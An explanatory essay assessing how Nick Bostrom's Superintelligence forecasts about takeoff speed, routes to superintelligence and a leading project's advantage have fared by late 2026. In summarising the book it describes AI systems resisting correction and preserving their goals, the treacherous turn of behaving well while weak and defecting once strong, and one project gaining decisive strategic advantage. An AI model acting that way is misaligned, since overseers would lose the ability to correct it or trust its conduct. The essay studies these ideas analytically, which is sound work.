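# Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): how its expectations about takeoff, route and control have held up

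## What the book predicted, and how firmly

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if people build machines far more intelligent than themselves. Oxford University Press published it in July 2014, when Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. He argued that such machines could follow soon after machines of ordinary human ability, that the first of them might gain control of the future, and that its makers would find that machine very hard to control.

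Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general when the chapter on artificial intelligence took over the project, according to Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, as did Sam Altman, who then ran a startup accelerator and now runs OpenAI. In The Spectator's *‘How can we be certain a machine isn’t conscious?’* (2022), Bostrom recalled that when he began writing, almost nobody outside science fiction was thinking about the subject. Even a sceptical essayist, in Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), credited the book more than any other with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious".

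When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, essentially every AI system in use was narrow, able to do only one kind of task. In his first chapter Bostrom listed spam filters, Siri, face recognition at border crossings and IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He wrote that Google's search engine was arguably the greatest AI system yet built. He described neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, as one important technique among several, and declined to rank them above the others. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks, were still about four years away.

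### The argument in outline

Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His argument starts with human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical adult, and proceeds from there to superintelligence. Miles Brundage's early review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, lists the other routes Bostrom considered, including genetic enhancement, brain-computer links, and whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer). Bostrom thought AI was the most plausible route. People can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and processing power, but they can do very little of that with a brain.

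Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called it fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades to centuries. Its speed depends on optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and on recalcitrance, how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's version begins with a seed AI, an initially modest AI that can repeatedly improve its own design. At a point he called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort that improves it.

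Bostrom also thought the range of human intelligence was narrow. Brundage reports that Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. A system that improved steadily would then spend little time at human level. Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that was "likely to swoosh right by" Humanville Station, his name for that level.

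If one project went through takeoff well ahead of its rivals, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. What happened then would depend on the system's goals, and two further theses make that worrying. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage gives the example of a mind as able as Einstein's whose only aim is to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will probably share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, the theses mean that a superintelligence could have a goal nobody would endorse and good reasons to resist correction while pursuing it. According to The New Yorker's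 *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom liked to compare our position with that of gorillas, which are close to extinction while another primate species dominates the planet.

On control, Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would by default do what its makers literally asked. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of his, gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Testing might not reveal the fault, because an AI could behave well while it is weak and pursue goals that conflict with its makers' once it is strong enough, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. He sorted possible systems into four types: oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; sovereigns, which act on their own towards broad goals; and tools, which are not agents. He found most intuitively appealing safeguards much less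 safe than they look.

### Forecasts, conditionals and concepts

Bostrom was more confident in some of these claims than in others. In his preface, quoted in the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), he warns that many of his points are probably wrong and says that he placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately. He also considered the rival views substantially worse, including the common one that people could ignore the prospect of superintelligence for the time being. His qualifiers matter when checking the book against events, because if he wrote that something might happen, its failure to happen by 2026 is only weak evidence against him.

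Bostrom gives a date or a probability for very few of his statements. Far more are conditional. He says, for example, that if human-level AI arrives, superintelligence will probably follow fairly soon, and that if one project gets far enough ahead, it could dominate. A decade of slow progress in AI would not have counted against either claim. Brundage complained that many newspaper writers missed this when they tried to rebut Bostrom by citing the limits of the AI of the day. Bostrom claimed that keeping very capable systems safe would be hard enough to justify starting early, even if those systems were decades away.

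Other statements are conceptual. The clearest case is the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so no number of well-behaved machines could refute it. Events can only show whether the possibility matters in practice, which depends on whether the machines people build end up with goals their makers did not intend.

An expectation is *borne out* if what Bostrom expected has happened, at roughly the strength he gave it. It is *contradicted* if its date has passed or its condition has been met, and the result was clearly different. It is *not yet testable* if the date or condition still lies ahead. Conceptual claims are judged only by the practical expectations Bostrom drew from them.

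One conditional claim in the first chapter is hard to judge. Bostrom reported a common view that human-level understanding of language is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general human-level intelligence. Anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would "in all likelihood" already have one that could do everything else the human mind can do, or be "but a very short step" away. By June 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA could converse well enough that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, declared that the singularity had arrived, as The Spectator recounts. More than four years later, AI does a great deal of skilled intellectual work, but still not everything that people can do. The evidence leans towards contradicting the claim, because the passage gave a reader in 2014 no reason to expect years in which machines talked fluently but lacked many other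 human abilities. A defender can reply that LaMDA only sounded as if it understood, and that real understanding came later, together with the other abilities, which may be right.

### The dated statements

The clearest dated forecast in the first chapter is in a table of game-playing programs. Bostrom noted that, as of 2012, the Zen series of Go programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the rank of a very strong amateur, and that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If that rate continued, he wrote, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". That would be about 2022, or 2024 if the decade is counted from the book's publication.

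In March 2016, less than two years after the book was published, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen world Go titles, by four games to one. According to *What is superintelligence?* (2016), no program had beaten any professional in a fair game as late as September 2015. Go has no single undisputed champion, so the prediction could arguably be dated instead to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, three games to none. Measured against either match, the predicted date was at least five years too late.

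Strictly speaking, Bostrom's forecast was never tested, because he wrote "if this rate of improvement continues" and the rate did not continue. DeepMind combined tree search, which Zen already used, with deep neural networks, and the programs jumped several ranks at once. As a result, the date a reader would have taken from the forecast was too late. The error is minor, because the forecast was a routine extrapolation in one row of a table and nothing else in the book depends on it. Still, it is one of the few places where the book gave a date that has since passed.

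The other dates come from a set of surveys. The surveyors asked four groups when they expected "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do the work of "most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person does. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. These are the median answers, as Bostrom gave them:

| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
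|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association for AI | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Hundred most-cited AI researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People usually quote the combined median of 2040, which matches the answer from the conferences on general AI. The other three groups' dates for a 50% chance were eight to ten years later. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and might not be representative.

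No machine met the definition by the end of 2022. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance should expect it not to happen nine times out of ten, so this result supports the forecast only weakly. The 2040 and 2075 forecasts can't be tested yet, and the definition will make them hard to judge when they can be. "Most human professions" includes nurses, electricians and cooks, so a machine could do nearly all desk work and still fall short. The looser notion of human-level AI, which covers only intellectual work, is much easier to meet. People who agree about everything AI did in 2026 could therefore still disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived.

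One of Bostrom's three disagreements with the experts was about timing. Their median estimates left a 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, and he thought that was too low. He did not say which earlier years the extra probability should come from, so he could have kept their midpoint of 2040. Nothing can settle the point before 2075, but his only correction to their timing allowed for more delay, and that direction has aged badly.

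Bostrom also gave a higher probability than the survey respondents to superintelligence arriving relatively soon after human-level AI. The combined sample put the chance at 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, while the most-cited researchers put it at 5% and 50%. He also expected more extreme results than the respondents did, and thought a very good or very bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. Neither disagreement can be tested yet, because both concern what happens after human-level AI.

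Bostrom drew what he called a "weak conclusion" from the surveys. He thought human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later, and that superintelligence might follow fairly soon after. Almost nothing that could have happened since 2014 would contradict this. It rules out only the confident view that nothing of the kind will happen this century, which was the view Bostrom was writing against.

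In the same chapter, Bostrom suggested that technologies that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already exist as laboratory prototypes. This rule of thumb has held up fairly well for large language models, since by 2014 researchers were training small neural networks to predict and translate text. Bostrom's list of what AI could do at the time does not include those prototypes.

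### How Bostrom's own dates have moved

Each time Bostrom has since revised his expected timing, he has moved it earlier. In 2014 he wrote that the intelligence explosion might still be many decades off. In July 2022 he told The Spectator that there had been "some contraction of the timelines" and that a kind of technological phase transition was approaching. He added that all the leading laboratories now had safety teams, but thought they should possibly take the issues even more seriously. By September 2025 he was saying "It's all happening now" in an interview with the London Standard, quoted in Noor Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. In the same interview he described the world as "on the track towards" AI as intelligent as people. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he and Rogan agreed that superintelligence could emerge within a few years rather than decades,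 according to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of the episode and not a transcript.

These remarks are Bostrom's own judgement and do not test the book's predictions, but they show that he no longer holds the relaxed view of dates he held in 2014. The sequence of events he expects has changed much less. In the 2022 interview he still thought the date when machines overtake people mattered less than how long they would then take to become far cleverer. The Spectator reported his estimate of that interval as potentially weeks or even days.

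## How fast AI passes from human level to superintelligence

In Superintelligence, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, though he could not exclude a slow one. He admitted that nothing so large had happened so quickly "outside myth and religion", but he still thought a takeoff, if it came, would "likely be explosive". A moderate takeoff could last anywhere from months to years, so his prediction allows for a takeoff of five years as well as one of five hours. It is therefore a weaker claim than saying that takeoff will take days or weeks.

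Critics often argue only against the five-hour takeoff. James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), takes Bostrom to mean a takeoff of "days or even hours", and most of his objections work only against a takeoff that fast. Bostrom partly invited this reading with his image of a train rushing through Humanville Station, and by quoting Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that passes from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month.

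The speed of a takeoff affects how much people could do while it was happening. In a takeoff of hours, they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. For one lasting years, Bostrom imagined digital workers flooding the labour market, mass protests by the people they replaced, and governments under pressure to guarantee an income. Even years would be little time to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them.

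### The equation and what drives it

Bostrom's argument rests on one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom called his equation for the speed of takeoff qualitative because there is no agreed way to measure any of its three quantities. The equation is still useful for separating how much effort goes into improving a system from how much improvement each unit of effort produces.

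The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world, including chip designers and academics. A seed AI contributes almost nothing at first. Bostrom expected the human contribution to grow early on, because a system that reached human level would attract money and researchers. After the crossover, when the system supplies most of the effort, every gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

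The effect of this feedback depends on recalcitrance. Suppose people supply a constant effort *c* and the system puts all its intelligence *I* into improving itself, so the total effort is *c* + *I*. Let *c* = 1, so the crossover is at *I* = 1, and let the system start at *I*₀ = 0.1. The constant *k*, which sets the overall difficulty, is one year.

| Recalcitrance | Kind of growth | Start to crossover | Crossover to 100 times that level |
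|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, *k* | Exponential | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| Falls as the system improves, *k*/*I* | Infinite after a finite time | 20 months | 8 months |
| Rises as the system improves, *kI* | Roughly steady | 4 months | 95 years |

With constant recalcitrance, total effort grows by the same factor every year. With falling recalcitrance, effort grows and each unit of effort adds more intelligence, so intelligence becomes infinite at time (*k*/*c*) ln(1 + *c*/*I*₀), which is ln 11, or about 2.4 years. No real machine could do this, and Bostrom noted that physical limits would intervene. With rising recalcitrance, the growing difficulty cancels the growing effort, and the system eventually adds about one unit of intelligence a year.

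All three systems improve at the same rate at the moment of crossover, so measuring that rate alone would not show which of them would become a hundred times more capable in eight months and which would take most of a century. The assumption about recalcitrance therefore determines the result. Feedback speeds up any takeoff, but it does not guarantee an explosion.

Bostrom's best-known numerical example assumes falling recalcitrance. A system has been doubling in capacity every 18 months when it reaches the crossover. Its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover its capacity has grown a thousandfold. He offered this as an illustration and said many other trajectories were possible. Growth in the example becomes infinite about a year and a half after the crossover, so even this takeoff is moderate by his definition.

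### Were the easy gains still there to take?

Bostrom therefore needed reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, and he relied heavily on "overhangs", his term for resources that a new system could suddenly put to use. A hardware overhang would exist if the first human-level program ran on modest machines, because its owners could then buy far more of them. He estimated that a project running on a PC could expand by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. A content overhang would exist if the program had not yet read what people have written. He imagined a distant successor to Watson that understood text as well as a ten-year-old and could read the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He also thought a single missing insight might hold up the whole field, and that finding it would then take AI from below human level to far above it in one step.

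In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace set out the chapter's argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held. She suspected that developers would have used up both overhangs before reaching human level, and pointed out that each could give only a one-off boost anyway. The case for explosive growth then depends on a huge increase in optimization power. Grace agreed that a promising system would attract more effort, but plenty of projects do so without ever supplying most of their own inputs.

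Grace used Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If the company makes searching 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next round of improvements arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Grace also looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relation between funding and measures of technical progress, some of which were close to straight lines. This is one example from another field, and she said she had not looked into it further, but it shows that progress does not always speed up when effort rises sharply.

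Events have supported Grace's view of the overhangs. Developers trained large language models on much of the public internet, in very expensive data centres, long before the models could do an adult's work. Bostrom imagined a machine that first learns to read and then reads the library. In practice, the models learnt to read by training on the library, which left them much less to gain from it afterwards. Bostrom had allowed for the hardware problem, though. One reason he didn't rule out a slow takeoff was that the first human-level system might need supercomputers that nobody could multiply cheaply.

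The best reply to Grace, from the discussion under her post, is that a machine which has already read everything and thinks much faster than a person only needs to reason as well as people do to be well beyond them overall. On this view, developers used the overhangs early, and the benefit is still to come, when people lose their last advantage. This seems right, but it gives little indication of how long that will take.

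Fodor's main objection is that Bostrom's arguments are circular, because each assumes that some step is rapid to conclude that the whole process is rapid. Even if the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small, Bostrom still needs a reason to think that researchers will cross it quickly. Similarly, we can't tell from how fast an AI reads how fast anyone can design a better one. Fodor adds that science does not advance in days, because new technology takes experiments, prototypes and factories, and greater intelligence cannot simply eliminate the time these require.

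Fodor's argument from the pace of science applies only to the period before takeoff. He reasons that until machines match people, only human-level minds will be working on AI, so progress must go at a human pace. But Bostrom's takeoff begins when machines match people, and its speed depends on what a laboratory can do once it can run thousands of copies of a capable researcher. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, at least for a fast takeoff. Experiments in AI research are mostly training runs, which need computing time but no factory for each new idea. They could still slow a takeoff from days to years, but that would be consistent with Bostrom's prediction.

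### Years of human-like machines

Whether AI has passed human level slowly enough to rule out a fast takeoff depends mostly on when it reached that level. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a reasonable early candidate for the starting point. It could explain a contract, write a passable essay and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects about as well as many educated adults. By December 2026, three years and nine months had passed without a superintelligence. Counted from GPT-4, the takeoff has not been fast, but it could still turn out to be moderate.

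Many people would reject that starting date, because nobody could leave GPT-4 to do an afternoon's work unsupervised, and most intellectual jobs involve longer tasks than that. If human-level AI means a system that can do whole jobs, the transition to superintelligence may have begun only in late 2026, or may not have begun at all. In that case its speed is still an open question, and even a fast takeoff remains possible.

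A test by the research group Epoch AI supports the later date. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and often missed the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. However, Epoch's employees are specialists, and human-level AI is defined by the abilities of a typical adult, so a model could fail this test and still qualify.

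Bostrom remarked in 2025 that the phase of human-like AI had lasted unexpectedly long. But the same year, according to Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan*, he said he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments". Both remarks can be true if AI has improved quickly but the human range has turned out to be wider than he thought, or less like a single line. In the book he drew one scale from a mouse through a chimp and a village idiot to Einstein, with AI as an arrow moving along it. The models of 2026 have no single place on that scale, because they know more than any person but still make research mistakes that a good employee would not.

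Under that drawing, Bostrom made one of his firmest predictions, that building a machine as generally capable as a village idiot would "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than improving it until it was much smarter than any human. The part about time is easy to satisfy. GPT-4 came nearly 67 years after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which many people treat as the start of the field. If GPT-4 counts as the village idiot, superintelligence could arrive as late as the 2080s without contradicting him.

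Bostrom's expectation that AI would pass quickly from human level to superintelligence cannot yet be tested in the form he gave it. The more vivid version, in which AI barely slows at human level and reaches superintelligence a month later, is contradicted if GPT-4 had reached human level.

The first chapter's claim that every other human ability would come with language, or very soon after, has held up less well. Almost four years after GPT-4, Epoch's results suggest that AI still doesn't have all the other abilities, which contradicts the claim as Bostrom stated it. But he was right to link language with general ability, because training on language produced unusually general machines that could also write programs and solve mathematical problems. Language would have been a good bet in 2014 as the route to general AI.

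### How close is the crossover?

New evidence about Bostrom's crossover arrived in 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

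The first of these figures is weaker evidence about the crossover than it seems. Bostrom defined optimization power as quality-weighted effort, and lines of code are a poor measure of that. Grace's arithmetic about Google also applies here. If writing code once took 40% of an engineer's time and now takes none, the engineer works about 1.7 times as fast, however much code is produced. The rest of the job, such as deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish, becomes the bottleneck.

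The estimate of 26% is closer to what Bostrom had in mind, since leading a piece of research includes some of those decisions. It is well short of half, but the odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose from less than 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3 in six months. At that pace, they would have reached 1 to 1 before the end of October 2026, though a projection from two points deserves little weight. Anthropic also relied on ratings from its own models, and Epoch found that models rated their own output above better human work.

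Neither figure includes contributions from outside Anthropic. Its models also improve because other companies design better chips, investors pay for more data centres, and academics and rivals publish ideas. These contributions count on the human side of Bostrom's inequality, so the crossover could still be some way off even if Claude led most of the research inside Anthropic. The evidence shows that the system's share of the effort is growing, as Bostrom expected, but that people still supply most of it.

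### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend and recently joined its board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. The estimate comes from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from 16 November. Christiano had long been known for expecting a gradual takeoff. A reply under Fodor's essay quotes his 2018 argument that "things are usually preceded by worse versions". The two views are compatible, because a series of steadily better versions can still arrive very quickly.

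He also wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. In Bostrom's terms, that would deliberately cut optimization power. Bostrom allowed for this possibility, since he expected effort to grow during the takeoff unless people acted to prevent it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about how fast AI would advance in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). Kokotajlo thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected that progress would then probably speed up a great deal. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve AI using a fixed stock of computing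 power and roughly fixed data, and perhaps make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

This is a disagreement about recalcitrance. With hardware and data held fixed, further improvement can come only from better software, so the question is whether each software advance makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. Erdil did not rule out an explosion, but he thought the existing evidence was too weak to make it likely. Even the explosion the two men debated, a decade of progress in half a year, would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

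In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how soon AI's effects arrive. Bostrom could accept much of that, because his concept of takeoff concerns what a system can do and doesn't directly cover how quickly hospitals or banks adopt it.

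Their other doubt is about the takeoff itself. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. AI research includes both kinds of task. A computer can check whether a change made a training run cheaper, but it is much harder to check whether a new line of research is worth a year's work. If models keep improving mainly at the first kind, the second will hold back the feedback that Bostrom's explosion depends on.

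## Which technology came first, and whether one project can pull ahead

In 2014 Bostrom compared five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Having several routes made him more confident that people would eventually get there, because if one was blocked they could take another. He was less sure which route would get there first. In the book he wrote that superintelligence "might plausibly" come first through AI, and in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation from the same year, he said we don't know which path will get there first.

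Bostrom expected little from three of the routes, and so far he has been right. He estimated that picking the best of ten embryos would add at most 11.5 IQ points, and picking the best of a hundred at most 18.8. Repeating the selection over several generations would add more, but each generation takes twenty or thirty years, and a child selected as an embryo when the book came out would be only eleven now.

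Bostrom doubted that brain implants would make healthy people much cleverer, because the eye can already send nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, and the slow part is making sense of them. Implants are still mainly medical devices, such as those that let some paralysed people move a cursor by thought. Bostrom thought networks such as the internet would mostly help the other routes. The internet did, because text people had put online became training material for language models.

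### Copying a brain

Bostrom divided whole brain emulation into three steps. First, technicians would preserve a brain, perhaps by turning its tissue into a kind of glass, cut it into thin slices and scan them with electron microscopes. Second, software would trace the nerve cells from slice to slice, rebuild the three-dimensional network and match each part to a mathematical model of that type of cell. Third, a powerful computer would run the whole network, connected to a virtual world or a robot body. This would require knowing how the brain's basic components behave, but not how thinking works. The copy would have to be able to do the same intellectual work as the original brain, but would not have to predict what that brain would have done next.

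Brain emulation needed better machines but no new theory, so Bostrom thought a strong case could be made that it would eventually succeed. He also expected it to be slow. He cited a roadmap that put the necessary technology around mid-century, and he was more confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years than he was that AI would not. His colleague Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called it "far outside current capabilities". AI researchers disagreed about its promise. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) reports a survey that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was included by 46% of the respondents from the conferences on general AI, but by none of the most-cited researchers.

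Bostrom pictured progress moving from the roundworm *C. elegans* to the honeybee, mouse, monkey and human. Biologists had mapped the connections between the worm's 302 neurons by the mid-1980s. But they did not know how strong each connection was, or which ones excite the next cell and which inhibit it, so nobody could use the map to simulate the worm.

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues used the same wiring to build a simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and help a fly to start feeding. The simulation used one simple model for every neuron and could not learn, so it was some way from doing everything a fly's brain does. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published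 a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about a five-hundredth of the animal's brain, along with recordings of activity in that tissue.

The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Bostrom's forecast runs until about 2029 and looks very likely to prove correct.

Bostrom's prediction that AI would probably arrive before brain emulation has held up better than his reason for it. He thought that even if emulation advanced quickly, programmers would learn techniques from partial emulations and use them in brain-inspired AI. Language models do use neural networks, an idea that came from biology decades ago, but almost nothing in them comes from scanned brains. AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse, since the fly map depended on machine learning to trace neurons through millions of images.

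Bostrom also considered whether people should promote emulation as the safer route, because an emulation might inherit human motives. He was doubtful, because AI would still arrive later and people would have to survive two dangerous transitions. AI is now so far ahead of emulation that the choice has more or less disappeared.

### General ability from text and computing power

Bostrom thought somebody could probably, in principle, write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer, but that anyone was unlikely to work out how in the near future. He also considered brute force, mainly re-running evolution. Simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of animals within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and even a century of steady improvement in computers would not provide enough computing power. He added that a cleverer search might reduce the requirement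 by five orders of magnitude, or by twenty-five.

The low end of his range comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵, more than ten trillion times fewer. Part of the difference comes from gradient descent, which calculates which way to adjust every connection in a network instead of trying changes at random. A commenter in the reading group pointed out in 2014 that this alone might save ten orders of magnitude. Another part comes from training GPT-4 on text written by people, whose brains had already evolved.

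What Bostrom did not foresee was that a network trained only to predict human text would pick up translation, programming and much else as its makers added data and computing power. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured part of this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When they divided computing power well between a larger network and more training, the error in its predictions followed a simple rule:

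prediction error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cut the error by about 11%. These seemingly small reductions came with large gains in the models' abilities.

Bostrom came closest to anticipating large language models in an article for The Conversation, where he wrote that massive amounts of hardware could partly substitute for deep mathematical insight. He disliked the prospect because developers might then succeed without fully understanding what they were building. His description fits these models quite well, although his example was genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution.

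### How large is the leading project?

Bostrom left open how large the first successful project would need to be. He thought a system with many parts that need careful tuning would probably take a large programme, but one that depended on a few basic principles might be within reach of a small team, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. Language models fit neither case neatly. The basic method is simple enough for a small team to reproduce at small scale, but using it to build a frontier model takes enormous data centres. Bostrom was thinking mostly about how many ideas a project would need, but when progress comes from scaling, the main expense is computation.

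Several companies can afford to train leading AI models. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Not all of this pays for training models, but no lone hacker can compete with spending on this scale.

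*Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a later chapter, lists a better chance for small projects as one drawback of better hardware. Better hardware does help small projects reach any fixed level of ability, because it makes last year's achievements cheaper to repeat. But at the frontier, the richest developers have used cheaper computing to train larger models. For the same reason, Bostrom's remark that AI research needs only a personal computer, and would therefore be hard to monitor, has held up poorly.

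He also expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. As of early December 2026, the leading American developers were still companies. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the main bills before Congress would regulate these companies, and that one would put government evaluators inside them. The prediction applies only once officials believe takeoff is near, so it cannot be tested yet.

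### How long a lead has to be

Only a few developers can pay for frontier training, but one of them could still get far ahead of the others. Bostrom thought a project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a machine or a tyrant, but a world democracy or global norms with effective enforcement would also count. An advantage does not automatically lead to a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to rule the world, although Bertrand Russell and others proposed launching or threatening a first strike.

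Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast the takeoff is. Bostrom gave the example of a one-year takeoff in which a project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reaches the crossover. The same is true whenever the lead is longer than the time from crossover to strong superintelligence. The table keeps Bostrom's proportions and the six-month lead.

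| Length of takeoff | Final stretch | Where the rival is when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 1 week | Has not begun its takeoff |
| 1 year | 3 months | 3 months short of the crossover |
| 3 years | 9 months | 3 months past the crossover |
| 10 years | 30 months | 2 years past the crossover |

A six-month lead would be decisive in a takeoff lasting days, but probably not in one lasting three years. Six months would still be enough if the final stretch of a three-year takeoff lasted only three months.

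To estimate realistic leads, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The second country was behind by about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Gaps in AI have been towards the short end of that range. GPT-4 had no equal for about a year, until Anthropic and Google released comparable models in early 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, about four months after OpenAI first previewed such a model. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

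These gaps fit Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years. He may have underestimated how fast a rival can copy the leader. He thought a project might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader asked why a government with access to the leader's code would not simply run it. A thief who obtains the file containing a trained language model can run the model, given enough chips.

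Paul Christiano's more basic objection, in the same post, was that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a better tool still does less research than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Brundage reports a related doubt from the economist Robin Hanson, who saw intelligence as a collection of many separate skills, with no single place where one project could improve them all.

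Scaling has weakened Christiano's arithmetic, because a company that spends $200 billion a year would need only a fiftyfold gain to reach the same total. Other readers replied that a project could win without outproducing the world, and pointed to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru, who had a few hundred men and many local allies. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs. But he agreed that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

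### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

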